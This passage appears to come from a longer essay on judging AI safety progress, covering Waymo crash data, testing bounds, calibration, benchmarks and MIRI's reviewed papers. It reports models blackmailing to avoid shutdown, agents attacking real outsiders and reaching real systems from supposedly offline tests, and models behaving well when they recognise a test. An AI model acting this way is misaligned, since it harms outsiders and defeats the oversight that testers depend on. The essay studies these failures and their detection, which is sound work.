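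An outside count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the general picture. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), though the cars did worse than people in Austin. The IIHS count covers 2021 to 2024, so it reflects older software, and it includes crashes without injuries.

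Waymo's engineers had no theory that predicted how a neural network would behave on a street it had never seen. They made self-driving work for ordinary city driving by testing the cars with people ready to take over, fixing the mistakes they found, and opening service one city at a time.

Waymo's cars did less well on freeways. Waymo has compared them with human drivers on surface streets, so the good results were never strong evidence about freeway driving. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it offered them, according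 to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second halt in California that year, so the first repairs had not been enough.

A closed freeway lane is a clear case of distribution shift. The cones, signs and barriers differ from site to site, and a road that was open yesterday may be closed today. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so its crash statistics could not have revealed the problem. But testers don't need a theory of learning to think of construction zones, and a more thorough set of ordinary tests might have caught this failure. It is therefore better evidence against trusting an average than against testing.

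### What testing without a failure can show

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, which makes them much harder to study by driving. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression for the probability of a clean record equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, which is why the limit for failure-free tests is 3/*n*.

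In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that far.

In January 2025, however, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but counting the crash as a failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and with two failures it is about 6.3/*n*. Over 271 million miles, the limits for zero, one and two failures are 1.1, 1.7 and 2.3 deadly crashes per 100 million miles. So the miles alone do not yet prove that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. They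 probably are, since the mistakes that injure people are often the ones that kill, but this is an inference from less serious crashes.

Proving that Waymo's cars are ten times safer than the 2016 figure would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. Waymo's total grew from about 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Quartz, to 271 million in June. At that pace, Waymo would need another twelve years to complete the test, and it would have replaced the software many times by then.

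The target for aircraft, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, is far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a failure.

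Their most interesting argument concerns repair. One could object that testers don't need to wait, because they can fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. The rate after *k* stages fitted the line

$$\ln p_k = 0.24 - 1.415\,k$$

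so each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of what it had been. That is excellent progress. A flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second, which makes the target roughly three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs, and the line reaches it after 23 repairs.

People have to see a bug before they can fix it, so the falling failure rate that makes repairs worthwhile also makes the next repair slower. Each bug takes about four times as long to appear as the one before, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Waiting for that last bug would take up three-quarters of all the testing time.

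Adding backup versions of the program doesn't avoid this, because testing can't rule out the shared failures that worried Leveson. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. Engineers who assume the failures are independent would expect both versions to fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would think their system about a thousand times safer than it is.

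Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower standards or give up on measuring such reliability by experiment. This is a strong argument against relying on testing alone, but it doesn't show that proof is better. They add that no experiment could show whether formal verification produces safer software than backup versions do at these failure rates, so anyone who prefers proof needs other reasons for it.

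The argument also has less force for some AI systems than for aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes hundreds of times less testing than demonstrating one failure in a billion hours, so a large fleet can come close to doing it by driving. Software is also easy to copy. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an aircraft system, but an AI company can run a million simulated conversations at once, which would cut their million years of testing to about one. For language models, then, running enough tests is often less of a problem than making the tests resemble real use.

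### Facts and confidence

Pretraining gives a language model a reason to be well calibrated. Suppose that in some context "yes" is the right next word 60% of the time. If the model gives it probability *p*, the average loss is

$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* is 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how well this can work. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the pretrained model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points.

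After OpenAI trained the model further on human feedback, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 7.4 points, probably because this training rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. If "yes" is correct 60% of the time, a model that always picks "yes" is right 60% of the time, while one that picks it 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model towards certainty. Here, a few lines of theory account for a side effect that developers found by experiment.

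Later figures are not directly comparable, because researchers now usually ask models to state their confidence. Michael and colleagues found an average gap of nine points in models from 2024 and 2025, which is no better than GPT-4's. ChatGPT's forecasts about geometry problems were about 50 points too high. Models can answer far more questions correctly than they could in 2023, but there is little sign that their confidence matches their accuracy any better, and common scoring rules that reward guessing probably don't help.

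Factual accuracy has improved much more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares models on questions typical of real ChatGPT use, with web search available. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, made at least one major factual error in 22% of answers, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so in 4.8%. At the newer rate, someone who reads ten unrelated answers still has a 39% chance of seeing at least one major error. But the rate fell by nearly four-fifths between two models released months apart, and OpenAI had no general theory of why language models make things up. This is what one would expect if the building-first position were right.

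### Training models to behave as intended

Factual errors are easier to grade than bad conduct. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

The researchers first had to find out why the model misbehaved. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself. They came to think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One clue was that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

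Training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15% on three tests of this kind. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples.

The team achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These conversations look very different from the tests because the AI in them has no tools and nothing to gain. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

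Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Even 1,000 runs without blackmail would show only that the rate was below about 0.3% in scenarios like those in the test.

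Varying the training conversations by adding descriptions of tools also improved behaviour on the tests, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that variety can spread reward-seeking as well, so it matters what the varied tasks have in common. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical final alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. What a model learns from the final examples therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

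Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. They do not think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. This is close to Soares's worry, because without a theory the team could repair a fault it had found but could not derive where the repair would stop working.

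In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results on ethical advice, which carried over surprisingly far, are compatible with this claim, but it suggests they are not typical.

### The July 2026 test

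A more serious failure occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

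Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs involved the company's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

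In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person who was not part of the exercise. When the researchers asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

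Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably learned to give good ethical advice. It did give good answers here, but they did not reliably predict how it acted. The researchers suggest that the model's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this without details of the training.

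Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it never attacked. That may be real progress, but the researchers think Opus 5.5 behaved this way partly because it more often recognised that it might be taking an alignment test.

### Whether people found the failures in time

Dewey expected informative failures to appear before AI systems could do enormous harm. The blackmail results fit his forecast well. Researchers found the problem in a harmless setting, identified a likely cause, and fixed much of it within about a year.

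The July incident fits less well. The failure did come early, but people found it only because a general security monitor flagged unusual network traffic three days after the behaviour began. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that several such incidents had a common fault, which was that nobody was watching: "You just don't test without monitoring."

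Early failures are useful only if people notice them, and Anthropic found some of its own only by looking back. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months, until August. A later search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad.

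Fixing one developer's model doesn't automatically fix another's, either. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors. OpenAI had probably done most of the model's training before the July incident, so this is weak evidence that developers can't learn from such failures. But it shows that a more capable model can be less reliable in this respect than the ones it replaces.

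Better monitoring and more realistic exercises could have revealed most of these failures sooner. UK AISI has since made internet access something that testers must justify, and it is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. Testing of this kind would not be enough if a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, and it detects 99% of tests. Testers would then see misbehaviour in

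$$0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.2\%$$

of their runs. More runs would only make them more certain of the wrong number. With perfect detection they would see nothing, and the 3/*n* bound would keep falling while the real rate stayed at 20%.

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They found that newer Anthropic models were more aware of alignment tests than older ones, and that models generally did not attack when they noticed the test. A tester who sees fewer attacks from a newer model therefore can't tell from that alone how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

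## How progress is judged

Developers want to count a falling attack rate as progress, even when the model may have recognised the test. Soares doubted that people could tell whether they were getting closer to solving a problem they didn't formally understand. Yet researchers constantly judge progress without a formal understanding, mostly by comparing benchmark scores, and many of those judgements have held up.

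### What benchmark scores measure

The statistician David Donoho makes a strong case for benchmarks in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He attributes machine learning's rapid progress to researchers who share their data and code and compete on tasks with an agreed score. Anyone can rerun a rival's work, change something and see whether the score improves, without knowing why the method works. The leading AI companies now publish scores but not their training data or code, so outsiders can confirm that a model does well but usually can't find out which change was responsible.

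If thousands of teams compete on one test for years, they may learn its quirks instead of the task. To check this, Benjamin Recht, Rahimi's partner in the alchemy speech, and three colleagues built new ImageNet test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the main new set than on the original, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If teams had mainly been learning the old test's quirks, their later gains would have shrunk on new pictures.

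Much of the drop in accuracy on the new pictures came from how Recht's team chose them. The team asked online workers whether each picture matched its label, and selected pictures with about the same level of agreement as the old ones. Because each picture got only a few votes, some confusing ones were included by chance. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So a benchmark can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to their accuracy on new pictures chosen to match the old ones.

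This reassurance about rankings applies less well to language models, which train on much of the web and may have seen the questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic test. The leading models did about as well as on the original, but some other model families did noticeably worse. A model may also identify the test it is taking. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), one model guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

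*Winner's Curse?* (2018), by D. Sculley, Rahimi and two colleagues at Google, describes a different fault. It cites older methods that matched or beat their supposed replacements once they were properly tuned. Suppose two methods are equally good, but a team tries 50 settings for its own method and only two for the old one. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 50 will be about 2.25 points above average and the best of two about 0.56, so the new method will appear to be about 1.7 points better.

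This problem persists in 2026. Diaz-Rodriguez complains that a single score is inconclusive when several changes push it in different directions, and that reviewers mistake size and complexity for depth. Researchers can fix a weak baseline by tuning it as thoroughly as the new method, which takes computing power but no theory.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one number and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores rose closely with general capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety.

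Users still benefit when a model makes fewer errors, even if the improvement comes from greater capability. Ren's finding matters more for deciding what safety researchers should work on, since some scores will probably improve without them while others won't. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessors but attacked outsiders more often than two of them, so in 2026 nobody can assume that a more capable model will be safer.

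### Marking guesses

Some benchmarks give the less reliable of two models the higher score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the usual marking scheme, which awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 20% sure of its answer. Under this scheme it can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt, so it should guess. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and the model should decline to answer. Kalai and his co-authors recommend a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. For a model with confidence *p*, guessing then pays only if

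$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which is true exactly when } p>t$$

If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a nine-point penalty only above 90%. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers strictly right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give "I don't know" fewer points than an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts.

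OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much this matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model on accuracy, but lower if a wrong answer loses more than about a twenty-fifth of a point. Under the one-point penalty, both models would have scored better by declining every question, but their instructions mentioned no penalty. Kalai et al. therefore propose "open rubric" tests in the May 2026 *Nature* version of their paper. These tests state the penalty and check whether a model declines more often when the penalty is larger. Kalai et al. want to change popular benchmarks this way because specialised tests for invented facts rarely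 appear on leaderboards.

A test can also ask the model for a probability. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a well-known one in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For a forecaster whose real confidence is *p*, the expected score is

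$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so any exaggeration makes the expected score worse. For a model that is 20% sure, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 90% gives 0.65. The difference must be squared because otherwise reporting 20% would give 0.32 and reporting 0% would give 0.2, so the rule would reward false certainty.

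Brier's rule is closely related to the penalties for guessing. Multiply the marks by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, then average over every threshold from 0 to 1. A model that answers whenever its confidence *q* is above the threshold gets

$$\int_0^q(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt=-\tfrac12q^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

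This equals half a point for being right, whatever the value of *q*, minus half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore summarises how a model would do across the whole range of penalties.

The Brier score, where lower is better, mixes calibration with knowledge. A forecaster who says 50% and is right half the time scores 0.25, while one who says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores closely tracked general capability, while a separate measure of calibration did not.

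Decision theory has changed what counts as progress here, at least for people who adopt these rules. It showed that a popular measure rewards the wrong behaviour, and it supplied a better one. This didn't require an understanding of neural networks, because the argument applies to any forecaster, including a student taking an exam. But the theory doesn't determine how much more to penalise a wrong answer than no answer. People have to decide that for each use, because a wrong answer is much worse in a prescription than in a quiz.

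### Checking a theory

A theory also needs yardsticks. One is whether its assumptions hold for real systems. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model fresh from pretraining should get some facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. Their theorem covers facts with no pattern to them, such as birthdays. Let *s* be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *N* the number of examples, *m* the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *δ* a measure of miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

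$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

A well-calibrated model will get at least 18% wrong if 20% of the examples are one-off birthdays and *N* is 100 million. With only 100,000 examples, the third term is 33 points, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The bound is also weak when *δ* is large, and OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration became much worse after pretraining. The theorem therefore explains why a model invents birthdays at first, but not why a finished chatbot still does, which the researchers explain with their argument about marking.

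A stronger check is whether a theory predicts a measurement that nobody has made. Diaz-Rodriguez gives an example from the theory of gradient descent. Theorists proved that when a straight line can separate two classes of data, training a simple linear model moves the line towards the one with the widest possible margin, which is the line an SVM finds. They extended the result to some deep networks, which implies that a network's margin should keep widening after the network classifies every training example correctly. Researchers measured the margin in networks trained on digits and small photographs, and it did widen.

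Theories about machines that don't exist yet are harder to check this way. Funders deciding whether to support such work usually ask experts.

### The review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results, and MIRI sent five, all on highly reliable agent design. Christiano, three other technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the four written papers. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which was still confidential.

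Overall, the reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better. It described software they had built for reasoning about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any chosen depth, which bears on how a system could trust its successor. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. Both advisers who reviewed it doubted that practical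 AI systems would face the problem, because they didn't expect such systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. Expert recognition of the difficult mathematics therefore didn't settle whether it was relevant to AI.

MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative but thought they had missed the importance of two papers on logical uncertainty. One gave a way to assign logically consistent probabilities to mathematical claims, so that the probabilities of incompatible claims never add up to more than one. The other gave a way to learn patterns. After processing enough digits of π, for example, it would assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 3 or 5. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, but he was interested in the fact that the simplest methods for the two tasks weren't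 compatible.

Attempts to combine them led to the fifth result, logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices and sets them so that no trader with realistic computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The two sides could judge the same fact differently. One reviewer objected that an algorithm was useless in practice because it took exponential time. Soares counted that running time as progress, because earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all.

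MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, a poor review is weak evidence against progress. Soares gave one of the papers a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer. Suppose the chance is 20% if the paper is real progress and 5% if it isn't. Someone who initially gives progress a 50% probability should lower it to 46% after a poor review and raise it to 80% after a good one. Several poor reviews would count for more if the reviewers judged independently, but not if they all lacked the same background.

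Soares's forecasts could also be tested. He expected mostly lukewarm reviews and was right, but he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers called another paper's result incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in its main proof but expected that the authors could fix them, and MIRI published clarifications.

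The next year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but the review helped raise its annual support for MIRI to two and a half times the previous level. A favourable review is good evidence if the funder chose the reviewer beforehand, but weaker evidence if the funder asked many people and found one who was enthusiastic.

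Yudkowsky suggested a different measure in comments that Soares published with his reply. He thought progress in AI safety at that stage mainly looked like "progress in conceptual clarity". One early proposal for a safe off switch had failed completely, but he still counted it as progress because it showed people what they had to solve. He expected successful ideas to look so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that". Many good ideas fit this description, but trivial ideas also look simple, which makes failure hard to recognise. A better test would be whether people who learn the idea avoid mistakes that others make.

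The advisers agreed strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, all the leading systems use deep learning, and MIRI says the field has made too little progress. The reviewers' doubts about relevance have therefore held up, although logical induction was a better result than their judgment of the earlier papers suggested.

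### Tests that models recognise

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model questions such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

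In that experiment, the researchers told the models what to look for, so it measured whether the models could find it, not whether they would look without being told. It also confirmed Sculley's worry about tuning. An earlier study had chosen its questions to suit one model, and using those questions for every model could lower a score by up to eight points, while the oldest and newest OpenAI models differed by only five.

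Models also show signs of recognizing tests when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* cites internal signs of this in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and in under 1% of real conversations that Claude users had agreed to share. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may be aware of a test without revealing it in its reasoning, so it isn't enough for testers to discard the runs in which a model mentions a test.

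Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The difference could be because the most obviously artificial scenarios were also the most obviously dangerous. In one run the model considered that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured. Work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

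Experiments that change a model's internal activity give better evidence of what causes its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), using this method to adjust a model's awareness of being tested shifts its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift vary between models. Testers therefore can't apply the same correction to every model's score.

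The distortion can be small. If a model with DeepSeek's two rates suspected a test in a fifth of its runs, testers would see unsafe behaviour 36% of the time instead of 39%. The distortion becomes serious when a model recognises nearly every test and its good behaviour depends on recognising them. More capable models are also better at recognising tests, which is another reason safety scores can rise with capability. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was probably right to decline, and didn't need a theory to make that decision.

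### Which judgements need a theory

People don't need a theory to judge something they can check later with the resources they have. They can compare two models on new questions, count factual errors in real conversations, or count crashes. If models keep improving on a benchmark but stop improving in use, these checks can also show that the benchmark needs replacing.

Choosing what to count may need some theory, but often only a little, as with the argument against rewarding guesses.

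Theory is most needed for judging how a model will behave in conditions that nobody can safely test, especially if the model may behave well because it recognises tests. More test runs won't help, since the 3/*n* limit applies only to the conditions tested. Testers need some account of why the model behaves as it does. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, UK AISI hopes that theory will supply "predictive indicators of failure", such as a measurement during training that shows when a model is likely to start scheming. It complains that most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are "post-hoc stories".

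Such a theory could be much narrower than MIRI's account of ideal reasoning. Researchers could test it by deliberately training some models to behave well only when they recognise a test, then asking a second team to use the theory to identify those models. A theory that passed would deserve some trust, though less when applied to models that had learned to hide the same habit without being deliberately trained to.
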